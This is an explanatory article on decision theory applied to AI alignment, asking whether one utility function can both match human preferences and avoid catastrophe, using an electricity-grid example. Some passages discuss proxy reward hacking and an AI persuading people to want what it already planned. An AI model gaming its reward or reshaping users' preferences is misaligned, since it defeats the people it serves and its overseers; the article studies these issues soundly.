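# Alignment compatibility theorems: can an AI respect human preferences and safety constraints at the same time?

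## The question and the decision theory behind it

An alignment compatibility theorem is a mathematical result showing that at least one possible utility function for an AI system both agrees with human preferences and steers the system away from catastrophe. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. These theorems belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Most of the tools used in them come from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and are about eighty years old.

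Suppose an engineer at an electricity company asks an AI assistant whether to replace the control software of a regional grid this weekend. The engineer estimates a 90% chance that the new software works and saves a lot of money, a 9% chance that it fails and the staff go back to the old software, and a 1% chance that the region loses power for weeks. The engineer wants to go ahead, but the company has told the assistant to avoid disasters, and a blackout lasting weeks would be one.

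Suppose the assistant makes every decision using a single utility function. If it uses the engineer's own numbers, it will recommend the replacement, which carries a 1% chance of disaster. If it assigns the blackout a much lower utility, it will recommend leaving the old software alone, but then it no longer ranks the options as the engineer does. Whether any single utility function can meet both demands depends on the exact meanings of "agree" and "avoid", and to define those words we must first define the things they apply to.

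### Lotteries and expected utility

An *outcome* is one way things may turn out. The grid case has three outcomes: new software, old software, and blackout. A *lottery* is a list of nonnegative probabilities, one for each outcome, that sum to one. In that order, the replacement plan is the lottery (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Doing nothing is also a lottery, (0, 1, 0), even though its outcome is certain.

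The *mixture* of two lotteries p and q with weight α gives each outcome x the probability α·p(x) + (1 − α)·q(x). If the company tosses a fair coin to decide between replacing the software and doing nothing, the engineer faces the half-and-half mixture (0.45, 0.545, 0.005). The theory treats the coin toss followed by the plan as identical to that single list of probabilities, so it cannot express the preference of someone who dreads the suspense of two draws more than that of one.

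A *preference relation* ≿ compares lotteries, where p ≿ q means that a person considers p at least as good as q. The preference is *strict*, written p ≻ q, when p ≿ q holds and q ≿ p does not. When both hold, the person is *indifferent*, written p ~ q.

The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(p) = Σ p(x)·u(x), summed over all outcomes x.

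If the new software has utility 1, the old software 0.98 and the blackout 0, the replacement plan has expected utility 0.90·1 + 0.09·0.98 + 0.01·0 = 0.9882. Doing nothing has 0.98, so the plan is slightly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a utility function u as *representing* a preference relation when, for every pair of lotteries p and q, p ≿ q holds exactly if EU(p) ≥ EU(q), so a single mismatch means that u does not represent the relation.

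### The four axioms

People do not carry tables of utilities around with them. They have preferences, and it is not obvious that preferences should behave as if such a table lay behind them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when they do, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In the usual modern statement there are four conditions, which hold for all lotteries p, q and r:

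1. *Completeness.* p ≿ q or q ≿ p, or both. "I can't compare them" is not an available answer.
2. *Transitivity.* If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
3. *Continuity.* If p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then there are weights α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.
4. *Independence.* For every weight α above 0 and up to 1, p ≿ q holds exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.

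The continuity axiom matters for safety. The engineer prefers working new software to the old software, and the old software to a blackout. Continuity then requires that the engineer accept some nonzero chance of a blackout, perhaps one in a billion, to get the new software. A person who refuses every such gamble, however small the risk, violates the axiom.

Independence can be illustrated by an engineer choosing between two plans for changing the grid, when a regulator will block either plan with probability one half. If the regulator blocks the change, the engineer's choice makes no difference. Otherwise, it matters as much as it would have without the regulator. The plan that was better without the regulator is therefore still the better one to submit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence explicitly, and Fishburn and Wakker (1995), who traced its history, write that its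 absence caused great confusion until Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

All four have critics, including some within AI safety. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, and explored preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. The title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) challenges both completeness and continuity, because non-Archimedean utilities allow one outcome to be infinitely worse than another.

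### From preferences to numbers

When there are finitely many outcomes, a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents it. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The proof that the axioms imply a utility function is short, and it explains what the utilities mean.

There are finitely many outcomes, so by completeness and transitivity the person can rank them from worst to best, treating each as certain. If the best and worst are equally good, the person is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant works as a utility function. Otherwise, we assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. In the grid case, the best outcome is the new software and the worst is the blackout.

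The old software ranks between the new software and a blackout. To measure its utility, we give the engineer a choice between keeping the old software and taking a gamble that yields the new software with probability α and a blackout with probability 1 − α. The engineer keeps the old software when α = 0 and takes the gamble when α = 1. By continuity, the two options are equally good at some α in between. By independence, a larger chance of the better result is always an improvement, so there is only one such α. This α is the utility of the old software. The figure of 0.98 above therefore reflects the engineer's appetite for risk, since it means the engineer would accept at most a 2% chance of a blackout to get the new software.

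We can rank lotteries that involve all three outcomes by reducing them to gambles between the best and the worst. In the replacement plan, we can swap the 9% chance of the old software for a 9% chance of the equivalent gamble. By independence, the engineer is indifferent to the swap. The 9% splits into 8.82% for the new software and 0.18% for a blackout, so the whole plan becomes a gamble with a 98.82% chance of the best outcome and a 1.18% chance of the worst. The chance of the best outcome, 0.9882, is the expected utility we calculated before. Such swaps turn any lottery into a gamble between best and worst, where the chance of the best is the lottery's expected utility. Since a larger chance of the best is always an improvement, ranking lotteries by preference gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

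Results of this type are called representation theorems. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that this one is strikingly economical, because one number per outcome encodes the preferences over all of the uncountably many lotteries. Once the two ends of the scale are fixed, the engineer needs only a single number.

The ends of the scale are a matter of convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u represents a preference relation, so does a·u + c for any positive a and any c. Multiplying the engineer's utilities by 100 and subtracting 50 turns them into 50, 48 and −50. The plan now has an expected utility of 48.82, which is still higher than the 48 for doing nothing, and every other comparison also stays the same. The theorem's uniqueness clause is the converse, that two functions representing the same preferences can differ only in scale and starting point. Whether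 a utility of minus one million for a blackout is cautious or reckless therefore depends on the size of the gap to the blackout relative to the gap between the other two outcomes.

This clause already limits how cautious the assistant can be. If the assistant keeps utilities of 1 and 0.98 for the new and old software but lowers the blackout's utility from 0 to −k, the plan's expected utility becomes 0.9882 − 0.01k. The assistant therefore refuses the plan once k exceeds 0.82, because the expected utility falls below the old software's 0.98. With a smaller penalty, such as k = 0.5, it still recommends the plan but disagrees with the engineer about other gambles. For example, it would turn down a gamble with a 98.5% chance of the new software and a 1.5% chance of a blackout, which the engineer would take. If the assistant has to rank *every* pair of lotteries as the engineer does, the engineer's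 preferences determine its utilities up to scale and zero point. Extra caution is therefore possible only under a weaker notion of agreement.

Textbook proofs, such as Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, also cover the easy converse, that preferences represented by expected utility satisfy all four axioms. Any two numbers are comparable, and "greater than or equal to" is transitive, which gives completeness and transitivity. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so when two lotteries share a common part, that part adds the same amount to both sides and cancels. That gives independence, and a similar calculation gives continuity. Later sections rely on this result because it implies that if a person's preferences, or a safety rule read as a preference, break any of the four axioms, no utility function can match them exactly.

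### A definition in Lean

The theorem is an *existence theorem*, meaning it proves that a function with a certain property exists. Such proofs don't always show how to find what they prove exists. In any group of 367 people, for example, two share a birthday, but the proof doesn't identify which two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof does include a method for finding the function, which is to ask a person for the tipping points. The method only works if the person can answer such a question consistently for every outcome. Building a machine that uses the resulting numbers is a separate task.

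The idea of an alignment compatibility theorem goes back to *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which formalised the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean 4, a *proof assistant*, or program that checks every step of a proof written in its language. Jingyuan Li works on risk and insurance at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, and most of the paper is ordinary decision theory, but a late section on AI defines "aligned AI preferences". The definition combines an AI's preferences, which must satisfy the four axioms, with a set of human preferences, a principle of deference to them, a constraint about catastrophic outcomes, and a utility function that represents the AI's preferences. A compatibility theorem would settle whether anything can meet all of these requirements at once.

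"Alignment compatibility" is not an established term. Li's main text does not use it, and no other published result seems to go by that name. Li gives a GitHub repository, vNM-Theorem-pub, as the location of the code. In April 2026, the *Jingyuan Li* page on the economics index RePEc still listed the paper only as a 2025 working paper, with no journal version. No later revision appears to have come out.

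Li's printed continuity axiom is also faulty, because its premises are weaker than those of the one above. It applies whenever p ≿ q, q ≿ r and p ≻ r, which includes the case where q is p itself. In that case, the axiom yields a mixture of p and r that is strictly better than p, although r is worse than p. But by independence, mixing p with something worse always makes it worse. The two axioms therefore contradict each other if the person strictly prefers any lottery to another, so only someone who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms as printed. Lean cannot detect this fault because it checks only whether the theorem follows from the axioms, which it does. The definition of aligned preferences uses the same axioms and has the same problem.

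It looks like a slip. Li's own worked example of continuity has strict preferences throughout, and with strict premises in the axiom the contradiction disappears. (The prose, which Lean does not check at all, has a smaller slip: an illustration of the uniqueness clause multiplies 0.7 by 4, adds 1 and arrives at 3.5.)

None of this undermines the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, had already proved it in another proof assistant, Isabelle. The current text of that proof, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026), contains the full if-and-only-if statement for any finite, non-empty set of outcomes. It uses a different continuity axiom, which requires that whenever p ≿ q and q ≿ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q, where the weight may be 0 or 1. When q is p, a weight of 1 on p satisfies the axiom,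 so no contradiction arises.

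## What it means for an AI to agree with human preferences

Many formal definitions of alignment compare two rankings, a person's and an AI's. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes alignment as the degree to which two agents' rankings of outcomes overlap, and lists the exact meaning of "overlap" among the open questions. A compatibility theorem needs an exact meaning, and the stricter it is, the less room remains for safety. There are three main candidates:

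- *Full agreement.* For every pair of lotteries p and q, the AI considers p at least as good as q exactly when the human does.
- *Agreement on clear judgements.* The human gives a finite list of comparisons, such as "p is better than q", and the AI ranks each listed pair the same way. It can rank all other pairs however it likes.
- *The deference principle.* The AI must rank p at least as high as q if the human ranks p above everything that the human ranks q above, where "above" includes ties.

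The deference principle comes from Li's definition of aligned AI preferences, whose wording in Lean needs a separate look later.

### Full agreement

Because of the uniqueness clause, full agreement makes the assistant in the grid example exactly as cautious as the engineer. The engineer would accept up to a 2% chance of a blackout to get the new software, so the assistant would too, and a company couldn't set a limit of 1% without giving up full agreement.

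Whether an AI should copy its user's caution is debatable. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The mediocre restaurant takes reservations, while the fashionable one offers a 50% chance of a table. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre one. Clatterbuck and colleagues treat this as a difference in attitudes to risk, separate from how much each diner values the meals. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility combines the two because it is derived from choices between gambles. If the fashionable dinner has utility 1 and missing out has utility 0, the mediocre dinner has a utility above 0.5 for Kate and below 0.5 for Nate.

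Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for an AI that books a table. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude to risk that its developers set or tightly limit. Full agreement fits the proxy model and shares its main drawback, which is that an AI matched to a reckless user is reckless too.

### Never contradicting the human

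One way to loosen full agreement is to let the AI be indifferent where the human has a preference, or the reverse, as long as it never strictly prefers q to p when the human strictly prefers p to q. Over *all* lotteries, this condition is nearly as strong as full agreement.

To see why, suppose that the engineer and the assistant both satisfy the axioms, that neither is indifferent between everything, and that they never contradict each other. Some outcome must then be best for both. Otherwise, the engineer would strictly prefer their own favourite to the assistant's, and the assistant would strictly prefer the opposite. By the same reasoning, some outcome is worst for both. Now take any other outcome, such as the old software, for which the engineer's tipping point is a 98% chance of the best outcome. If the assistant's were 99%, the two would contradict each other about any gamble with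 a chance in between. Their tipping points, and therefore their utilities, must match for every outcome, so the assistant agrees fully with the engineer.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns to act so as to collect reward. They compared the true reward function, which measures what people want, with a proxy, the imperfect version that the system optimises. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and two reward functions are *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. When all policies are considered, including randomised ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result depends on a policy's value being linear in how often it leads to each state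 and action, much as expected utility is linear in probabilities. It still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

The example of a cleaning robot shows how much randomisation matters. The true reward is 1 for each of three rooms that the robot cleans, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. The proxy never reverses the true order if the robot picks a set of rooms, but it can if we allow lotteries. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, while a 50% chance of cleaning the attic has a true value and a proxy value of 0.5.

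The condition is strict because a single reversed pair violates it, however small the difference in value. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals that lose less than a set amount of value. They also note that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking in practice. An assistant whose tipping point is 98.1% contradicts the engineer only about a narrow range of gambles, and it may never face one.

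### Agreement on a finite list

A finite list of comparisons leaves more freedom in choosing utilities. Suppose the engineer makes four judgements: the new software is better than the old, the old software is better than a blackout, keeping the old software is better than an even gamble between the new software and a blackout, and the replacement plan is better than doing nothing. Let the new software have utility 1, the blackout 0 and the old software t. The first two judgements give 0 < t < 1, and the third gives t > 0.5. The fourth gives 0.90 + 0.09t > t, so t can be anything between 0.5 and about 0.989.

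The engineer's own value of t is 0.98, but an assistant with t = 0.985 also satisfies every judgement on the list. It is more cautious than the engineer, accepting at most a 1.5% chance of a blackout to get the new software. An assistant with t = 0.6 satisfies the list too, though it would accept almost a 40% chance of a blackout. Only further judgements or a separate safety rule can exclude this reckless assistant.

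A finite list of strict judgements always leaves some room for the AI's preferences to differ from the human's, provided that some utility function satisfies the list and there are at least three outcomes, because a small enough change to the utilities preserves every strict inequality. Skalse and colleagues proved a related result for finite sets of policies. They showed that some non-constant reward function never reverses the true one's ranking of any two policies in the set, yet does not rank the set identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Gambles between only the new software and a blackout show why the condition is needed. They differ only in the chance of the new software, so any AI that isn't indifferent between them either ranks them all as the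 engineer does or reverses every pair.

Another definition requires agreement only about the best option. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) counts a robot as exactly aligned in a given environment if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the human's. The paper also proposes a test in which the robot answers a finite set of questions about which course of events it prefers. The answers can prove alignment if the robot maximises a reward built from the same features as the human's. Disagreement about lower-ranked options doesn't matter in that environment, since the robot never picks them. It could matter in a different environment, where the best option may not be available.

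### The deference principle

The deference principle is harder to judge by eye, because what it requires depends on the human's preferences.

Suppose first that the engineer's preferences are complete and transitive. If the engineer considers p at least as good as q, then by transitivity p is also at least as good as everything that q is at least as good as, so the principle requires the assistant to rank p at least as high as q. Conversely, the principle applies to p and q only if the engineer considers p at least as good as q, because q is at least as good as itself. The principle is therefore equivalent to full weak agreement, which means that p ≿ q for the engineer always implies p ≿ q for the assistant.

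If the engineer's preferences also satisfy continuity and independence, the earlier argument shows that an assistant with a utility function must either agree fully with the engineer or be indifferent between everything. Other kinds of assistant are possible if the engineer's preferences violate continuity. For example, an engineer might always prefer the lower chance of a blackout and consider the new software only to break ties. No utility function represents these preferences, but an assistant that assigns −1 to a blackout and 0 to both kinds of software still satisfies the deference principle, even though it ignores the tie-breaker.

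Suppose that the human's preferences form a cycle. In an example based on one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a buyer prefers car a to car b for its speed, b to c for its safety, and c to a for its looks. The set of cars that a is at least as good as contains a and b, the set for b contains b and c, and the set for c contains c and a. None of these sets contains another, so the principle doesn't constrain how the AI ranks the three cars. If the buyer can also choose a wreck that is worse than all three, the principle still requires the AI to rank each of the three at least as high as the wreck.

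The principle never requires the AI to have cyclic preferences. In *Following the traces*, Bouyssou and Pirlot (2013) call the relation it is based on the *left trace* of the original preferences, and note that it is reflexive and transitive whatever those preferences are. It is reflexive because every option beats or ties with whatever it beats or ties with. It is transitive because if p beats or ties with everything that q does, and q beats or ties with everything that r does, then p beats or ties with everything that r does.

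However, the left trace can treat options as equal when they are not. Suppose there are only three repair plans, costing £1,000, £1,400 and £1,800, and the engineer ignores price differences below £500. The engineer prefers the cheapest plan to the most expensive, but is indifferent between the middle plan and either of the others. The cheapest and middle plans are each at least as good as all three, so the deference principle forces the AI to rank them equally, even though only the cheapest is strictly better than the most expensive.

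Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, avoids this by adding a second condition, that everything at least as good as p is also at least as good as q. The most expensive plan is at least as good as the middle one but not as good as the cheapest, so the middle plan no longer ties with the cheapest, and the three plans are ranked by price, cheapest first. Nishimura wanted to infer a person's true preferences from choices that contain mistakes. An AI with a utility function must satisfy independence as well as transitivity. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, extract a part of a person's preferences that satisfies both.

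### The indifferent AI

An AI that assigns the same utility to every outcome is indifferent between all lotteries. It ranks any lottery p at least as high as any other lottery q, so it satisfies the deference principle towards any human, as well as any list of judgements of the form "p is at least as good as q". It is also useless, and possibly dangerous, because it has no reason to choose the old software over a blackout.

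This trivial solution appears throughout the literature. Brown and colleagues point out that every policy is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere. Nishimura considers a rule that infers universal indifference from any choices, and calls it "most certainly unattractive". The trivial solution is a particular problem for Li's definition because the faulty continuity axiom leaves only indifferent AIs, which all pass the deference test automatically.

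A useful definition must therefore require the AI to share some of the human's strict preferences. Requiring only that the AI strictly prefer one option to another is enough if the human satisfies all four axioms, because weak agreement then becomes full agreement. But if the human's preferences rarely trigger the deference principle, the AI could meet this weaker requirement with a strict preference unrelated to the human's.

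For a finite list, the natural solution is to require the AI to have a strict preference wherever the human has one. The deference principle can be strengthened in a similar way. If p beats everything that q beats, but q doesn't beat everything that p beats, the AI must strictly prefer p to q. This excludes the indifferent AI whenever the human's preferences include such a pair. It can also exclude every other AI with a utility function, as it does for the engineer who considers the new software only to break ties. Since a suitable utility function may not exist under this stricter requirement, its existence has to be proved.

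### Which preferences count

All of these definitions take the human's ranking as given, but a person's choices, statements and considered judgments can give different rankings. Suppose the engineer has postponed the software update every Friday for six months, which implies a preference for the old software, but says in meetings that the update should go in as soon as possible. After spending a day working out what a blackout would do to local hospitals, the engineer concludes that the update is worthwhile only with repair crews on standby. An assistant that agreed with the engineer's choices would disagree with the statements, and it could not learn from either that the engineer would want repair crews on standby.

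The choice of ranking also affects which axioms are plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences are automatically complete if they are dispositions to choose and a person must choose something. If preferences are judgements about what is better, a person may have no judgement about some pairs. Most philosophers and decision theorists take the second view. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, keep both, describing a person by two relations. One contains the rankings the person finds obvious, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The other contains the person's observed choices between pairs, and is complete but may be intransitive. The obvious rankings are a natural source for a list of clear judgements.

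People's choices are easy to record, but it is hard to infer their preferences from them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that many recommender systems show people the items they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that these are the most rewarding. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, can't rule out that people are trying to *minimise* the satisfaction of their preferences. Asking people about their preferences has problems too. In their review of ways to measure attitudes to risk, Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones.

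Preferences also change, and an AI can change them. If alignment means only that two rankings match, an AI can achieve it by persuading the engineer to want what it was going to do anyway. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects for this reason to defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences, because that definition can't distinguish systems that respect people from systems that shape what people want. Using the engineer's ranking from before the AI had any influence would prevent this, but then the AI couldn't follow the engineer's change of mind about the repair crews.

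### Definitions without utility functions

None of the three definitions needs a utility function for the human, and we can drop the AI's too. The simplest version requires the AI to consider p at least as good as q whenever the human does. This is full weak agreement without the axioms, and it handles cycles differently from the deference principle. An AI with transitive preferences would have to be indifferent between the car buyer's three cars, whereas the deference principle lets it rank them. An AI that is indifferent between all options satisfies this version too, so dropping utility functions doesn't remove the need for strict preferences.

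Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and drop preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often depending on the context, and that a single reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. In their view, an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. *Position* (2024), a review of research on alignment between humans and AI, reports that researchers use intentions, preferences, instructions and values as targets, and it also adopts values as the target instead of preferences.

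A standard for the grid assistant might require it to always report the chance of a blackout and never start a replacement without a second engineer's approval. These rules capture details that a ranking of outcomes leaves out, such as who made the decision, but they don't provide a human ordering to compare with the AI's. A compatibility theorem could cover them only if someone first translated them into comparisons between lotteries or limits on what the AI may choose, with outcomes detailed enough to record who approved what.

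## What it means to avoid catastrophe

The company's instruction to the grid assistant, to avoid disasters, is as ambiguous as the demand for agreement. To make it exact, suppose that someone has marked certain outcomes as catastrophic, as the company has done with the blackout. Call a lottery *safe* if it gives those outcomes no chance at all, and *risky* otherwise. The safety demand in a compatibility theorem could then take at least four forms:

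- *Not among the best.* For every catastrophic outcome, there is some other outcome that the AI strictly prefers.
- *Finite penalty.* The AI's utility function places every catastrophic outcome a large but finite distance below the others.
- *Lexical safety.* The AI strictly prefers every safe lottery to every risky one. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.
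- *Threshold constraint.* The AI rejects any option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a set limit, such as 1%, and picks the best of the rest.

### Catastrophes below the best outcome

Keeping catastrophes out of the top rank is a weak condition. The engineer's own utilities satisfy it. So do utilities of 1 for the new software, 0.9 for a blackout and 0 for the old software, although an assistant with these utilities would prefer a guaranteed blackout to keeping the old software. The condition does exclude the indifferent AI, which doesn't prefer any outcome to a blackout.

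A natural fix is to require that every catastrophe rank below every safe outcome. This excludes the assistant that likes blackouts, but it doesn't limit how probable a catastrophe an assistant may accept, so the reckless assistant that gave the old software a utility of 0.6 also meets the requirement. To limit risk, a requirement has to constrain how the assistant ranks lotteries or the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

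### A large finite penalty

Suppose an AI that maximizes expected utility can either do nothing, with utility 0, or take an action with utility 1 if it causes no catastrophe and −1,000,000 if it does. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the action's expected utility is (1 − p) − 1,000,000p. This is positive when p is below 1/1,000,001, so the AI takes the action whenever the risk is smaller than about one in a million.

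A one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe may be tolerable for a single decision. But if the AI makes a million independent decisions at about that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. An assistant that handled a million such requests a day would reach that level of risk in a single day. To keep the total risk for a million decisions at 1%, each decision could carry a risk of only about one in 100 million, and the penalty would have to be about 100 million times the gain. The right penalty thus depends on how many decisions the AI will make, which its designers may not know.

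Whether a penalty prevents catastrophe also depends on how much the AI can gain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), on how neural networks could learn to care for people, includes a proof that a large enough penalty guarantees a permitted choice when the competing values have an upper bound. If those values can grow without limit, no fixed penalty is enough. For gambles like the one above, a bound on gains also limits the risk the AI will accept. If no gain exceeds 100 and the penalty is a million, the AI never accepts a chance of catastrophe above about one in 10,000.

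Raising the penalty further creates practical problems. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, warns that the reward signal becomes numerically harder to work with as a penalty grows without limit. A penalty may also fail to prevent the harm. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vehicle with a penalty of −100 for collisions may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if it misjudges the value of an unfamiliar situation.

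An infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the distinction between large and small risks, which safety requires. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. The chance of a deadly reaction is 20% for one drug, 1% for another and one in 100 million for the last. If a death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, because infinity times any positive probability is still infinity. Maximizing expected utility would then permit the doctor to give the patient any of them.

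### Why lexical safety contradicts continuity

Lexical safety avoids infinite numbers by ranking lotteries directly. But it is incompatible with the continuity axiom whenever the AI strictly prefers one safe lottery to another. Let p and q be safe lotteries with p ≻ q, and let r be a lottery that leads to catastrophe with certainty.

1. By lexical safety, q ≻ r, because q is safe and r is not. So p ≻ q and q ≻ r.
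2. By continuity, there is a weight α strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q.
3. That mixture has a 1 − α chance of catastrophe, which is more than zero. By lexical safety, q ≻ αp + (1 − α)r.
4. The mixture and q cannot each be strictly better than the other, so no preference relation satisfies both demands.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, no utility function can represent such preferences. If an assistant in the grid case lowers only the blackout's utility, to −k, it accepts a gamble between new software and a blackout whenever the chance of a blackout is below 0.02/(1 + k). This threshold shrinks as k increases but never reaches zero.

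The proof requires the strict preference between p and q. An assistant that assigns −1 to a blackout and 0 to both kinds of software satisfies all four axioms and lexical safety, but only because it has no preference about which software the grid runs on.

An AI with both lexical safety and an interest in good software must violate continuity, like the engineer who considers the new software only to break ties. The standard way to represent such preferences is to score each lottery with a pair of numbers. The first is minus the chance of catastrophe, and the second is the expected utility of everything else, which matters only when two lotteries have the same first number. As Smith recounts, Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but not continuity correspond to lists of utilities compared in this way. The doctor's drugs score (−0.2, 0),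 (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the safest one ranks highest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses such utilities to rank obeying a shutdown instruction above every other task.

The drawback is that the second number almost never matters, because two real plans for the grid will hardly ever have exactly the same chance of causing a blackout. If keeping the old software carries a risk of 0.0100000 and replacing it a risk of 0.0100001, the assistant keeps the old software, however much replacing it would save.

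### A limit on the chance of catastrophe

Engineers and regulators often use limits on the chance of catastrophe instead. Suppose the limit is 1%. Counting only ordinary benefits, a safe act is worth 1, and a risky act is worth 2 but has a 2% chance of catastrophe.

The risky act exceeds the limit on its own, but the AI can choose at random, taking the risky act with probability w and the safe act otherwise. This policy has an expected value of 1 + w and a 0.02w chance of catastrophe, which stays within the limit as long as w is at most one half. The best permitted policy therefore takes each act with probability one half and has an expected value of 1.5.

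No AI that maximises expected utility prefers this mix to both of the acts in it. The mix's expected utility is an average of the two acts' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the larger one. If the AI subtracts a penalty of k for a catastrophe, the risky act is worth 2 − 0.02k. Below k = 50 the AI always takes the risky act, and above 50 it always takes the safe one. At exactly 50 the two acts and all their mixtures tie, so the AI could still take the risky act every time.

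One objection to the coin toss is that half the time it leads the AI to take an act that is over the limit. If the limit applies to each act when the AI chooses it, the safe act is the best permitted option, and any penalty above 50 produces the same decision. But a penalty that works for one pair of acts may fail for another. If the risky act were worth 10, still with a 2% risk, the penalty would have to exceed 450 to prevent it. If it were worth 2 with a risk of only 0.9%, the limit would permit it, but the AI would take it only if the penalty were below about 111, so no single penalty matches the limit in both cases.

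We can also treat the threshold constraint as a preference relation that ranks every permitted lottery above every forbidden one and orders the permitted ones by their worth. This relation violates independence and continuity. It ranks the safe act above the risky act, which is over the limit. Mixing each act half-and-half with the safe act reverses this preference, violating independence, because the safe act is still worth 1 while the risky act becomes a permitted mix worth 1.5. Continuity fails because this mix ranks above the safe act, which ranks above the risky act, but adding any more of the risky act to the mix takes it over the limit and therefore below the safe act.

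### Constrained decision processes

The standard reinforcement learning model for problems with limits of this kind is the *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system takes an action in each state it reaches and collects rewards, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds further reward or cost functions, and the system must maximise its main reward while keeping the expected total of each added function within a limit. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and can happen only once, the expected total cost is the probability of catastrophe.

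A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), explains why we can't in general fold the limits into one reward. Doing so would mean finding the right exchange rate between reward and cost, called a *Lagrange multiplier* (50 in the example above), and then maximising the combined total. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but the constrained problem may have only randomised solutions. In that case, even at the right multiplier, the correct policy ties with many others, some of which break the limit.

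Another oddity is that the best behaviour in one starting state can depend on how likely the other was. In the post's example, a system starts in either a left or a right state. Moving from left to right earns main reward but uses up the safety allowance, while starting on the right adds to the allowance. If the system starts on the left with probability 0.5, the best policy always moves right. If that probability is 0.75, the best policy stays on the left two-thirds of the time when it starts there. An inspector who watched only the left state therefore couldn't tell whether the system was within its limit.

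Randomising is also hard to defend in public. The post mentions problems of accountability and explainability, and an electricity company would struggle to tell its customers that a random choice led to their blackout. But banning randomisation makes policies harder to compute. With randomisation, finding the best policy is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Without it, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is at least as hard as finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, a problem with no known efficient general method.

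These observations bear on the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the hypothesis holds exactly when a person's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time, and formalises the theorem in Lean 4. The fifth axiom requires that adding the same first step before two courses of events multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. The paper also gives a small constrained problem that violates independence and continuity, much as the threshold constraint above does.

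*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies that combines several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward therefore cannot reproduce lexical rankings, or rankings that maximise one reward once another reaches a threshold, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

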